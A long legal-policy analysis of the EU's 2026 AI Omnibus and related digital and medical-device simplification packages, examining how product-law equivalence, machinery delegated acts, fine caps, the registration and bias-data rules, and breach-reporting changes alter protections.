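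A high level of protection need not be the highest level or the existing one. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Germany's challenge to a directive on bank deposit guarantees that could reduce the cover offered by some banks' foreign branches. The Court held that the legislature did not have to adopt the highest protection found in any member state. Because the directive greatly improved protection overall, the Court accepted that some depositors might lose cover. This reasoning suits a merger that raises some protections and lowers others, like the one on pesticide residues. It is a weaker defence of an omnibus that only reduces protections, and the Court has not had to decide how much weaker.

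In areas that call for political and economic choices, the Court generally asks only whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. It also held in 2019 that legislators should normally have an impact assessment but may do without one if the situation requires it and they have enough other information. In that case, the Czech Republic had challenged a firearms law that the EU tightened without an assessment after the 2015 Paris attacks. A court could therefore uphold an omnibus that the Ombudsman had criticised as poorly prepared.

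The Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a second limit. It too calls for a high level of protection for health, the environment and consumers, but it treats at least the last two as principles, which courts use mainly to interpret and review the laws that implement them. Rights such as data protection and non-discrimination have more force. In 2011 the Court struck down a permanent exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices, and in 2014 it annulled a directive that made telecoms firms store everyone's connection data.

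In both of those cases the EU law itself permitted or required the interference. Repealing a duty to check an AI system for bias is different, because discrimination would remain illegal under other laws, though victims would find it harder to detect. A challenger would have to show that the Charter requires that particular safeguard. Article 114 also lets a member state ask the Commission for permission to keep a stricter national rule for reasons such as health, the environment or safety at work, but the Commission can refuse.

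### How the AI Omnibus was made

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, together with the data omnibus. As with the sustainability package, it prepared a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. According to the preamble to the final act, published in July 2026, compliance cost more than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

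The main pressure on the negotiators was a deadline. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties for Annex III uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. If Parliament and the Council failed to agree by then, firms would face the duties without the standards they needed to meet them. In the sustainability omnibus, the Commission had separated the postponement from the substantive changes. Here it put both in one proposal, so anyone who resisted a substantive change also put the postponement at risk.

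In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. They supported the aim of simplification but opposed some of the means. They wanted firms that judge their own Annex III systems not to be high-risk to keep registering them in the EU database, because outsiders could hardly check that judgement otherwise. They also wanted strict limits on using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. The final preamble allows such use only where "strictly necessary".

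Parliament and the Council settled their positions in March. Their talks on 28 April failed, mainly over whether AI in products such as machines and medical devices should remain directly under the AI Act. They reached a deal on 7 May that moved machinery to Section B and left the other product laws in Section A.

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act and the aviation safety law. The final act also amends the Machinery Regulation and bans AI that produces sexual images without consent, neither of which was in the proposal. In a recast of the AI Act, members would have needed an exception to amend a list of product laws that was not marked for change. In an omnibus, they could add a ban that protects people and remove a law from a list in the same negotiation.

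No institution published an assessment of how moving machinery out of the law's direct reach would affect safety. That is usual for changes made at this stage. The Commission complains in its 2026 plans that Parliament has stopped assessing its own major amendments and that the Council never started. It wants both to do so. But its examples of substantial amendments all add costs, such as extending a law to small firms or creating a new reporting duty, and none moves a product out of a law's direct reach.

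On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57. Another 174 members, more than a quarter of those taking part, abstained. The act took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

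## Letting one law stand in for another

The AI Omnibus lets product law stand in for the AI Act in two ways. For products that stay in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Commission can remove individual AI Act duties that the product law already matches. For machinery, now in Section B, it must add replacement rules to the Machinery Regulation. The difference matters most if the Commission is late, because a lift maker would then have to follow the AI Act in full, while a machine maker would have to follow only the Machinery Regulation's more limited rules on AI.

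### A precedent for banks

The EU already lets one law stand in for another on cybersecurity. NIS2, a 2022 directive, requires firms in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Under its Article 4, these duties and NIS2's rules on supervision and penalties do not apply to firms whose own sector has a law with requirements "at least equivalent in effect". The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) takes the place of these NIS2 rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

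Under Article 4 of NIS2, a sector law's security measures must match the ten that NIS2 lists, which include backups, staff training and checks on suppliers. Its rules on reporting incidents must match too, and national cybersecurity teams must have immediate access to the reports. The Commission's September 2023 guidelines on making the comparison listed just one equivalent law, DORA. The Commission had little to decide, because Parliament and the Council had adopted both laws on the same day in December 2022 and had written into each that DORA would take precedence for financial firms.

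Bank customers gained in several ways from DORA standing in for NIS2. NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. DORA's technical rules set the same outer limit but also require a notice within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major. Because DORA is a regulation, it took effect across the EU on 17 January 2025. NIS2 needed national laws, and 23 of the 27 member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

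The gaps appeared where the two laws define things differently:

- NIS2 covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption. DORA makes reporting compulsory for incidents with a high adverse impact and voluntary for threats. An attack that nearly stopped a bank's payments might be reportable under NIS2 but not under DORA.
- A member state can exempt certain institutions from DORA, including some public development banks. NIS2 then exempts them as well, so neither law covers them.
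- A bank's IT subsidiary is often not a financial firm in DORA's sense. It may have to follow NIS2 while the bank that relies on its systems follows DORA, so the overlap reappears inside the group.
- DORA requires financial supervisors to pass incident details to the cybersecurity authorities "in a timely manner", which is weaker than immediate access.
- States had to apply NIS2 from 18 October 2024, three months before DORA's duties began. Older guidelines from financial supervisors covered part of that period.

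Anyone comparing only the main duties of the two laws would have missed most of these.

### The equivalence clause in the AI Act

The clause the EU added to the AI Act is more cautious. Under Article 2(13), the Commission may limit a duty for high-risk AI in a Section A product only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and the limit does not reduce the overall protection under the AI Act.

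Article 2(13) covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which run from risk management to cybersecurity, and Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management and the duties of importers and suppliers. The Commission cannot use it to limit monitoring after sale, incident reporting or the duties of organisations that use a system. It changes nothing until the Commission adopts a delegated act that names the AI systems, the duties and the conditions. By contrast, NIS2's duties stop applying to a whole firm as soon as an equivalent sector law applies.

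The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start for Annex I products. Because the veto period can last up to six months, an act adopted on the last day could still be vetoed until February 2028.

The wording has three weak points. The Commission may choose whether to limit a duty but must adopt delegated acts, so it would be under pressure to produce a match even if it found no good one. The first condition refers to health, safety "or" fundamental rights, so a product law might pass by matching the AI Act on safety alone. The second condition should then block the limit, unless the Commission decides that a gain in safety makes up for weaker protection against discrimination. Finally, the clause contains no method for comparing two duties. The Commission must consult national experts, but no independent body has to confirm its judgement.

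The existing link between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act has a better safeguard. A maker can use the Cyber Resilience Act to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but must show in its declaration of conformity that the system reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires.

### One lift, duty by duty

Suppose a lift has a camera above its doors instead of the usual light beams, and software trained on pictures of passengers reopens the doors when it detects somebody in the way. The software is a safety component because its failure could injure people, and every new lift needs a notified body's involvement before it goes into service, so the system is high-risk. The product law is the 2014 Lifts Directive, which remains in Section A.

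| AI Act duty | Nearest duty in lift law | Could lift law stand in? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Assessment of hazards during design | Partly: no duty to keep reviewing the AI's risks in use |
| Data governance (10) | None | No |
| Technical documentation (11) | Technical file, with nothing on training data | Partly |
| Automatic logs and keeping them (12, 19) | Logbook for repairs and periodic checks | No |
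| Information for users (13) | Instructions for use, maintenance and rescue | Partly: nothing on the AI's known limits |
| Human oversight (14) | Alarm and rescue equipment | Partly |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (15) | Doors must not crush people | Partly: no duty to declare accuracy |
| Quality management (17) | Required on some approval routes | Only for makers who choose those routes |
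| Keeping documents, correcting faults, duties of importers and distributors (18, 20–24) | Very similar duties | Mostly |
| Cooperation from suppliers of AI (25) | None | No |

Lift law has no data governance requirements. A strict enough test of the finished product might protect people equally well, but existing lift tests were written for other technology. The main European lift standard calls for a door sensor that detects an object 50 millimetres wide at any height from 25 millimetres to 1.6 metres above the sill. A curtain of light beams that detects a rod of that width will also detect a child's arm. The same test would reveal little about the safety of a camera trained to recognise people. The camera might ignore the rod and still see most passengers, or detect the rod and miss a crawling child because its training pictures showed adults standing up.

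The Commission could accept lift law in place of the data duty if lift law required tests with many kinds of passenger, but the Lifts Directive has no such requirement. For hazards it does not deal with, the directive refers to the essential requirements of machinery law. Those will include rules on AI once the Commission has amended them, although its power to add such rules covers only AI in products under the Machinery Regulation. The amendment may also come too late, because its deadline is a year after the deadline for deciding what lift law already covers.

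The close matches are in the duties on documents, importers and distributors, for which a lift company already has one set of procedures. Firms may already combine their AI files with their product files, so Article 2(13) would save a lift maker little if the Commission applied it only to duties that closely match. Large savings would require the Commission to find equivalence for duties marked "partly" or "no" in the table.

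### What machinery law must take over

For machinery, the European Commission had planned only guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together, but the legislators used the final AI Omnibus to require delegated acts. The Commission must adopt these acts to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's list of essential health and safety requirements. The acts must reflect the "relevant" requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with those on quality management (Article 17), keeping logs (Article 19), monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73).

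Much depends on the word "relevant". *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the effect depends on what the acts contain. According to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, the British government expects the wording may let the Commission streamline further and adapt the requirements to the sector.

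Several AI Act provisions are not on the list:

| Provision not on the list | What already covers machinery |
|---|---|
| Keeping documents for ten years (Article 18) | The Machinery Regulation, for the same period |
| Correcting faults, cooperating with authorities, duties of importers and distributors (20–24) | Similar duties in the Machinery Regulation |
| Cooperation from suppliers of AI (25) | Nothing comparable |
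| Duties of the factory using the system (26) | Safety-at-work law, with stricter national rules allowed |
| Access to the AI files for equality bodies and similar authorities (77) | Nothing in machinery law; these bodies keep their other powers |
| Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (99) | Penalties set by each member state |

Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Omitting it reduces workers' protection less than it might seem, because EU safety-at-work law already requires employers to consult them about new technology that affects their safety, which is a stronger duty.

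The omission of Article 25 is more serious, because the AI Omnibus has just strengthened it. If someone turns a firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the firm must now disclose known limitations and provide technical access, or face fines. Suppliers of AI models and components must also agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. If the maker of the factory camera buys its recognition software from another company, the planned machinery rules may require the camera maker to document the training data. The camera maker would have no right under the AI Act to obtain that information, and would have to negotiate for it in the purchase contract.

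For high-risk AI in Section B products, Article 2(2) of the AI Act now leaves in force only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's final provisions. The rules on supervised testing schemes will apply once the sector law has taken over the AI requirements. Read literally, Article 2(2) also removes the Act's bans on certain practices and its duty to support AI literacy among staff for these systems, although the GDPR and equality law still apply.

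The Commission's power also covers less than the AI Act does, because it can add only health and safety requirements. Suppose the camera often mistakes a worker's headscarf for an obstacle and stops the robot whenever she walks past. Nobody gets hurt, but her team misses its targets and loses a bonus. The AI Act's data duty requires a provider to look for bias that could lead to discrimination. A machinery rule about health and safety might not cover this kind of bias, unless the Commission gives great weight to the requirement that it consider the AI Act's objectives.

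In Northern Ireland, by contrast, moving the requirements increases coverage. The Machinery Regulation applies there under the Windsor Framework, the agreement on trade after Brexit, but the British government has not decided whether the AI Act should apply too. According to the Department for the Economy, the new AI requirements for machinery will apply directly, whatever happens with the AI Act. The department expects the immediate effect to be small, since few machines are likely to count as high-risk at first.

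### If the machinery rules come late

For the delegated acts to apply by 2 August 2028, the Commission would need to send them to Parliament and the Council by early April, since the two can take up to four months to veto them. Machine makers would want the text much earlier.

The AI Omnibus has no fallback if the Commission misses the date. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show they meet the AI requirements in machinery law. But a standard only helps a manufacturer prove it meets a requirement, and the requirements on data and incident reports would not yet exist. Machinery law's general safety requirements would still apply, including its rules on self-evolving systems.

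The Commission has missed deadlines of this kind before. A 2012 law on biocides (products such as disinfectants and rat poison) required it to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, nearly four years late. Unlike the machinery rules, the biocides law included interim criteria that applied in the meantime.

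Parliament would also be in a difficult position if the acts arrived on time but were too weak. A veto would leave machinery without the new AI requirements until the Commission wrote another act. A veto would also need a majority of all members, 361 of 720. When Parliament approved the AI Omnibus, 231 members voted against or abstained, too few to veto a delegated act.

### Aircraft and cars under Section B

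The machinery law joins the laws that have been in Section B since the AI Act passed, including those on aviation and motor vehicles. For those older Section B laws, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. This duty has no deadline and is weaker than the one for machinery, which requires the Commission to ensure that the requirements are reflected and that protection is consistent with the AI Act.

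There is little progress to report so far. In July 2026, the preamble to the AI Omnibus still described these laws as taking over the requirements "in due course". The AI Omnibus also had to insert the instruction into seven more articles of the aviation law, because the 2024 Act had not covered every field in which the Commission writes aviation rules. Section B is not legally behind schedule, though, because firms in Section A do not have to comply until 2028 either.

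Aviation has made visible progress. The EU's aviation safety agency published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, before the AI Act existed. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on specifications for trustworthy AI, including requirements for managing training data. A specialist authority with its own engineers can start work without a deadline, and it knows far more about aircraft than the AI Office does.

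In 2022 the EU adopted rules for approving fully automated driving systems in cars. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, pass tests and report incidents after sale. These rules give substantial protection against crashes, but they predate the AI Act and do not cover fundamental rights, which the Act also protects. Section B can therefore work well for safety in sectors that already have strong supervision. There is much weaker evidence that it carries over the rest of the Act.

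### How detailed rules can loosen a law

Jan Pollex and Andrea Lenschow argue in *Many faces of dismantling* (2020) that governments and the Commission can hide cuts to EU environmental policy in non-legislative acts. Changes to technical annexes attract less attention than the repeal of a law, so opponents have less chance to organise.

The rules on diesel cars show how this can happen. EU law limits a new diesel car to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Cars passed the laboratory test but emitted several times as much on the road, so the Commission and a committee of member states introduced a road test. Their 2016 rules let new models emit up to 2.1 times the limit in that test, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams. Parliament considered a veto in February 2016, but 323 members voted against it and only 317 voted for it, short of the 376 then needed.

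Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court, and in 2018 the General Court held that the Commission had no power to change a limit set by Parliament and the Council. In 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment because the cities were not entitled to bring the case. The act weakened the written limit but improved enforcement. The road test still made cars cleaner than before, since the older rules had never forced them to meet the limit outside a laboratory.

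The machinery rules might also make AI requirements easier for machinery inspectors to apply, while a phrase such as "where technically feasible" could weaken the duty on training data. A member state or Parliament could challenge that wording in court, but an injured worker would probably have to do so indirectly, through a national case.

### The dispute over medical devices

The most heated argument about Section B concerns medical devices, which the EU regulates under the Medical Devices Regulation and a companion regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). IPN, a Portuguese innovation institute, reports in its summary *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* that Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to abolish Section A and move every product law in it to Section B.

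Olbrechts, writing for the manufacturers, said that Parliament's position neither deleted nor weakened the requirements for medical devices and only changed the route by which they would apply. *Medical AI at Risk*, a March 2026 paper by three legal researchers for the health campaign group Health Action International, argued that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful duties attached to it. Olbrechts assumed that the Commission would reproduce the requirements in device law, but the researchers pointed out that nothing guaranteed the date or scope of the acts that would do this.

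They also objected that safety law does not fully address biased training data or unequal results for different groups of patients, and that moving the rules would scatter them across many sector laws. The high-risk duties for these devices do not begin until August 2028 under either arrangement, which weakens their first argument, that hospitals already use AI and patients need the safeguards now.

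The researchers' best argument concerns hospitals. Software that reads chest X-rays might work well until the hospital buys a new scanner, whose sharper images cause it to make mistakes. Under the AI Act, the hospital must monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it and tell the provider about a risk. Medical device law puts its duties mainly on the manufacturer, who must monitor its products after sale but may not know about the new scanner. In factories, workplace safety law covers many of the same duties as the AI Act. That law also protects hospital staff, but it was not designed to protect patients from a wrong diagnosis.

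Manufacturers have good reason to object to duplicate assessments, but the AI Omnibus has already addressed much of the problem. Notified bodies will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the normal device assessment. Bodies approved under device law can do this before they are separately designated under the AI Act if they meet certain conditions on independence and expertise, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. A single application will cover both laws where the device law allows it. Moving devices to Section B would therefore save less on assessments than it would have before the Omnibus, and much of the remaining difference would be in the duties themselves.

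The Council refused to move all the product laws, and the compromise of 7 May kept medical devices in Section A. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that manufacturers must still follow both sets of rules, and that Article 2(13) is the means of limiting duplication. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade body, says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that this was not the outcome it sought. It attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

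Medical devices had a stronger case for exemption than machinery. Device law already requires clinical evidence, quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, and the Commission must now add several of these requirements to machinery law. Legislators exempted machinery instead, though they gave the Commission a deadline for filling the gaps.

The compromise may not last. On 16 December 2025, the Commission had proposed a separate revision of the device laws that would move both to Section B. According to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), the Commission's evaluation attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current rules. The French Sénat cites a Commission finding that 60% of health professionals said they had faced a risk of shortages between 2022 and 2024. Patients cannot benefit from a device that has left the market, so this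 is a serious argument for simpler rules. But those shortages arose under device law, which has had several extensions of its own, and before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, so they are poor evidence for removing those duties.

Few of those involved oppose simplification itself. The European Economic and Social Committee welcomed the revision by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions, on the understanding that it would fully protect patient safety. The International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) also asks that patient safety remain central to the reform. People with diabetes depend on devices such as glucose monitors, so both shortages and unsafe products could harm them.

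The notified bodies are more critical. After Parliament's health committee adopted its position, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a financial interest in such checks, but they also see what manufacturers get wrong. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

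The Council adopted its own position on 8 December 2026. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed progress on the reform but criticised the Council's text for lower AI safety requirements and fewer independent checks. It proposed reducing checks and fees only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. The Commission wants a political agreement by the end of 2026, which would leave negotiators only weeks to settle whether devices stay under the AI Act's direct duties.

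## Narrowing or widening duties while removing duplication

The AI Omnibus also changes duties unrelated to machinery or medical devices. The Commission presented its changes as simplification, but a change removes duplication only if another law still requires the same thing of the same firm. Otherwise, it reduces or increases the firm's duties. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Commission's proposed *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the final law.

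In that proposal the Commission said it had prepared no full impact assessment because the amendments were "technical in nature" and it expected them not to change which AI systems were regulated or the requirements for them. The proposal would still have removed firms' duties to train staff and to register certain systems. Parliament and the Council then changed which systems were regulated, so the Commission's reason did not hold for the final law.

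### Which components count as safety components

Under the 2024 Act, AI inside a product was a safety component if it performed a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission proposed no change. The final law keeps both criteria, but a component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such risks. The law also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. According to recital 7, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk.

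The exclusion is weaker than recital 7 suggests, because another new paragraph overrides it wherever a fault would endanger health and safety. The combustion software in the gas appliance therefore remains a safety component. The law firm Cooley describes the aim as preventing overclassification. For most products, the new wording probably just confirms what the old definition already meant when read carefully.

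AI inside a product is high-risk only if product law requires an outside check of that product, and the final law disregards checks required solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Suppose a wireless smoke alarm uses AI to tell smoke from steam, and needs an outside check only because of the radio that sends messages to its owner's phone. The AI would have been high-risk under the 2024 text but is not under the final law, although a missed fire is just as dangerous. Legislators had a reason to drop radio checks as a trigger for safety duties, since the link was arbitrary, but they put no other trigger in their place. General product-safety law has no specific duty to examine training data.

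### Staff training and the public register

Since February 2025 the Act has required firms that make or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about it. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage staff training. It argued that one rule could not suit every firm and that the duty burdened small firms most. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They argued that training makes staff aware of AI's risks, and that public encouragement should add to the firms' duty, not replace it.

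The final law keeps a weaker duty, under which firms must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they should document their training but do not have to certify each person's competence.

The Commission pointed out that users of high-risk systems must still train the people who oversee them. That requirement overlaps at most partly with the old training duty, because it starts in December 2027 at the earliest and does not cover other systems. An estate agent whose staff write to tenants with a chatbot has no other AI-specific training duty. The change therefore reduces firms' training duties, although the old duty was so vague that few firms could have known whether they met it.

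Some systems on the Annex III list may be harmless in practice. The list includes sorting job applications, but a program that only converts CVs into one format hardly affects who gets the job. The 2024 Act lets a provider judge such a system not to be high-risk if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons before sale and enter the system in a public EU register.

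The Commission proposed to abolish this registration and keep the written assessment, which national authorities can request. It considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. The EDPB and EDPS replied that some of these systems could still pose a significant risk, and that removing the public entry would tempt providers to claim the exemption without thinking it through. A company buying the software could also use the entry to check the provider's claim.

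Parliament and the Council kept the registration but deleted two items from it: the list of countries where the system is on sale and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The public will still see which condition the provider relies on but not the reasoning, which was the part outsiders could have tested. Authorities can obtain the full assessment, so the people who lose information are job applicants, journalists and customers. The deletion saves firms little work, since they have already written down their reasons.

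### Lighter terms for mid-sized firms

The 2024 Act gives small and medium-sized firms, those with fewer than 250 employees, simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines. The AI Omnibus extends both to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category but employ fewer than 750 people. The European Commission estimates this helps another 8,250 companies. It argues that growing firms face much the same difficulties as small ones and should not become subject to the full rules all at once.

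The Act sets each maximum fine as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover. For large firms the higher figure applies, and for small firms the lower. Take a firm with 500 employees and a turnover of 100 million euros:

| Breach | 2024 Act | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk duties (15 million euros or 3%) | 15 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Banned practices (35 million euros or 7%) | 35 million | 7 million | 35 million |

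The final law thus applies the lower cap to all but the worst breaches. It also lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, an option that the 2024 Act reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees. The final version excludes firms with partner or linked enterprises, which the Commission's version would have included if they still counted as small or medium-sized after taking those enterprises' staff and turnover into account.

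None of this removes a duplicated duty. Smaller firms must still apply the same rigour, so their systems should in principle be as safe, but the threat of penalties is weaker. The harm a system can do depends on how many people it judges, and a company with 300 employees can sell exam-scoring software to thousands of schools.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

Data protection law generally forbids the use of data about ethnic origin, religion or health, among other things. But a city that uses software to score applications for market-stall permits may need to know which applicants belong to a minority to tell whether the software disadvantages them. The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems where using such data was "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias.

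The Commission proposed to extend the exception to everyone who makes or uses any AI system or model, and to drop the word "strictly". The EDPB and EDPS accepted a wider exception in principle, but wanted to keep the word "strictly", limit the exception to serious effects, and have the law give examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify using it.

Parliament and the Council largely followed them. The exception now covers all AI systems and models, but only where the data is strictly necessary and the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The preamble gives scoring tools for public permits as an example. The firm must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. Before using the data, it must establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not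 be enough. Since the Commission's version also included this condition, the word "strictly" may affect the outcome of fewer cases than the dispute over it suggests.

This change is harder to classify than the others because it loosens a protection for the people whose data firms use but may improve protection for people whom a biased system would treat unfairly. The law creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, so the benefit depends on firms choosing to look for it. On balance, the change belongs with those that lower a duty.

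### Two bans that create an overlap

Neither the 2024 Act nor the proposal banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lewis Silkin credits Parliament with introducing bans on both, though the Commission's overview lists them as one.

A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material. If users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such pictures from a general image generator without major technical changes, the provider may sell it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, blocking requests and acting on reports of misuse. Users break the law only if they use the system for that purpose, so generating such a picture by accident is not a breach. The ban on sexual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

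According to the preamble, the same conduct may already be a crime, and member states must not punish anyone twice for it. An act meant to simplify the law therefore deliberately adds an overlap. The overlap is useful because criminal law mainly applies to whoever makes or shares a picture, while the bans also apply to the firm that sells the tool, possibly before there is a victim. The effect of the bans will depend on what regulators accept as "reasonable and adequate", especially for open-source models, because a provider has little control over copies that people have already downloaded.

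### Counting the changes

| Subject | 2024 Act | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety components | Safety function, or dangerous if it fails | Unchanged | Narrower; some products drop out |
| Staff training | Firms do their best to ensure sufficient knowledge | Commission and states encourage it | Firms support it, with no set level |
| Register of systems judged not high-risk | Entry with a summary of the grounds | No entry | Entry without the grounds |
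| Small mid-caps | Same terms as large firms | Lighter paperwork, lower maximum fines | The same, but full fines for banned practices |
| Sensitive data | High-risk providers, if strictly necessary | Everyone, if necessary | Everyone, if strictly necessary |
| Sexual images without consent | No ban | No ban | Ban |
| Child sexual abuse material | No ban | No ban | Ban |

None of these seven changes removes a duplicate, but others do. Both the proposal and the final law let testing organisations apply once for approval under the AI Act and product law, and set one approval procedure for systems that fall under both Annex I and Annex III. The final law also lets public bodies reuse their data protection assessments. It increases another duty as well, by requiring suppliers to give more help to firms that build high-risk systems from their products.

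| Effect | Proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a duplicate | 2 | 3 |
| Lowers a duty | 4 | 5 |
| Raises a duty | 0 | 3 |

The count omits the new dates, the changes of supervisor, and the provisions on machinery and equivalence, whose effect depends on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet adopted. It also gives a ban on abuse material the same weight as a shorter database entry. Some cases are debatable. For example, the Commission will no longer impose a binding template for plans to monitor systems after sale, but firms must still have a plan.

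Parliament and the Council softened all four of the Commission's proposed cuts and added a cut of their own on safety components. In the sustainability omnibus, by contrast, they had raised the turnover threshold for reporting above the Commission's figure. One difference is that the data protection authorities had published specific objections to three of the four cuts within two months of the AI proposal. The final law at least partly meets each objection. This does not prove that the objections caused the changes, because many governments and members of Parliament may have reached the same view independently.

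### One report for cyber incidents, and fewer reports of data breaches

The data omnibus contains a more substantial merger, a single entry point for reporting cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it, and one report could serve five laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. Reporting under energy and aviation rules would be added later. The Commission expects the entry point to halve the reporting effort for a large majority of organisations.

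Business lawyers writing for Conventus Law welcome an EU-level entry point for reports because parallel reporting channels cost money and fragment the information. The data protection authorities also support it but stress that the reports must be secure, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments rejected it because they feared its complexity and the risks to national security.

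The Council presidency's compromise text of June 2026 provides for national entry points instead, and ENISA would set up an information point. The Czech government welcomed the clearer definition of the national entry point and the flexibility it leaves. Firms active in several countries might still have to report in more than one place, so this version would remove less duplication. But a break-in at one entry point would expose only that country's reports.

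The entry point itself would leave reporting duties unchanged, as the Commission says, but the same proposal would narrow the GDPR's duty to report data breaches. At present, a firm must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains that the proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require firms to report only breaches that pose a high risk.

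A single form does not require either change, since it could also cover the current duties. The longer GDPR deadline also creates a new difference between the laws. After a first warning, NIS2 requires a fuller notification within 72 hours of discovery, which matches the GDPR's current deadline.

The higher threshold also removes a check on firms' own risk assessments. Firms currently have to warn the people affected only when the risk is high, and the proposal would apply the same threshold to reports to authorities, as McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* points out. Today, a firm that considers a breach moderately risky must tell the authority, which can disagree and order it to warn people. Under the proposal, a firm that mistook a high risk for a moderate one would tell neither the authority nor the people affected. Authorities could also miss patterns across breaches.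 If 40 shops used the same faulty software and each leaked a few hundred email addresses, the authority might receive 40 reports under the current rule and none under the new one.

The data protection authorities nevertheless support both changes. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement of February 2026, they expect a significantly lighter burden for organisations and no loss of protection for individuals. Their view deserves weight because they receive these reports and know how useful the minor ones are, though they would also benefit from receiving fewer. The change reduces a duty, perhaps with little loss of protection.

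### What else the data omnibus would change

The authorities firmly oppose the proposal's new definition of personal data. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to a research company that could not identify the patients, the records would not count as personal data for the company. The hospital, which keeps the key, would still have all its GDPR duties. The Commission says this codifies a recent judgment of the Court of Justice. The EDPB and EDPS reply that the definition goes well beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also object to letting the Commission decide, by implementing act, when coded data stops being personal. Every GDPR duty depends on this definition, so a small change in wording could cut protection more than the new reporting threshold would.

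Some of the largest savings also come from cutting duties. The Commission expects its data, AI and cybersecurity measures to produce one-off savings of up to 5 billion euros by 2029. About 1.5 billion of that would come from exempting certain cloud providers, mainly for older contracts, from rules that make it easier for customers to switch. The plan to merge five data laws into two would end compulsory registration for data intermediaries, firms that arrange data sharing between others. The data protection authorities want to keep specific safeguards and oversight for these firms.

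The proposal would also repeal the platform-to-business regulation of 2019, which protects businesses that sell through online marketplaces, app stores and booking sites. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* lists it as one of four acts to be repealed. The Commission's reason for the repeal is that the regulation overlaps with two newer laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the latter of which regulates the largest platforms.

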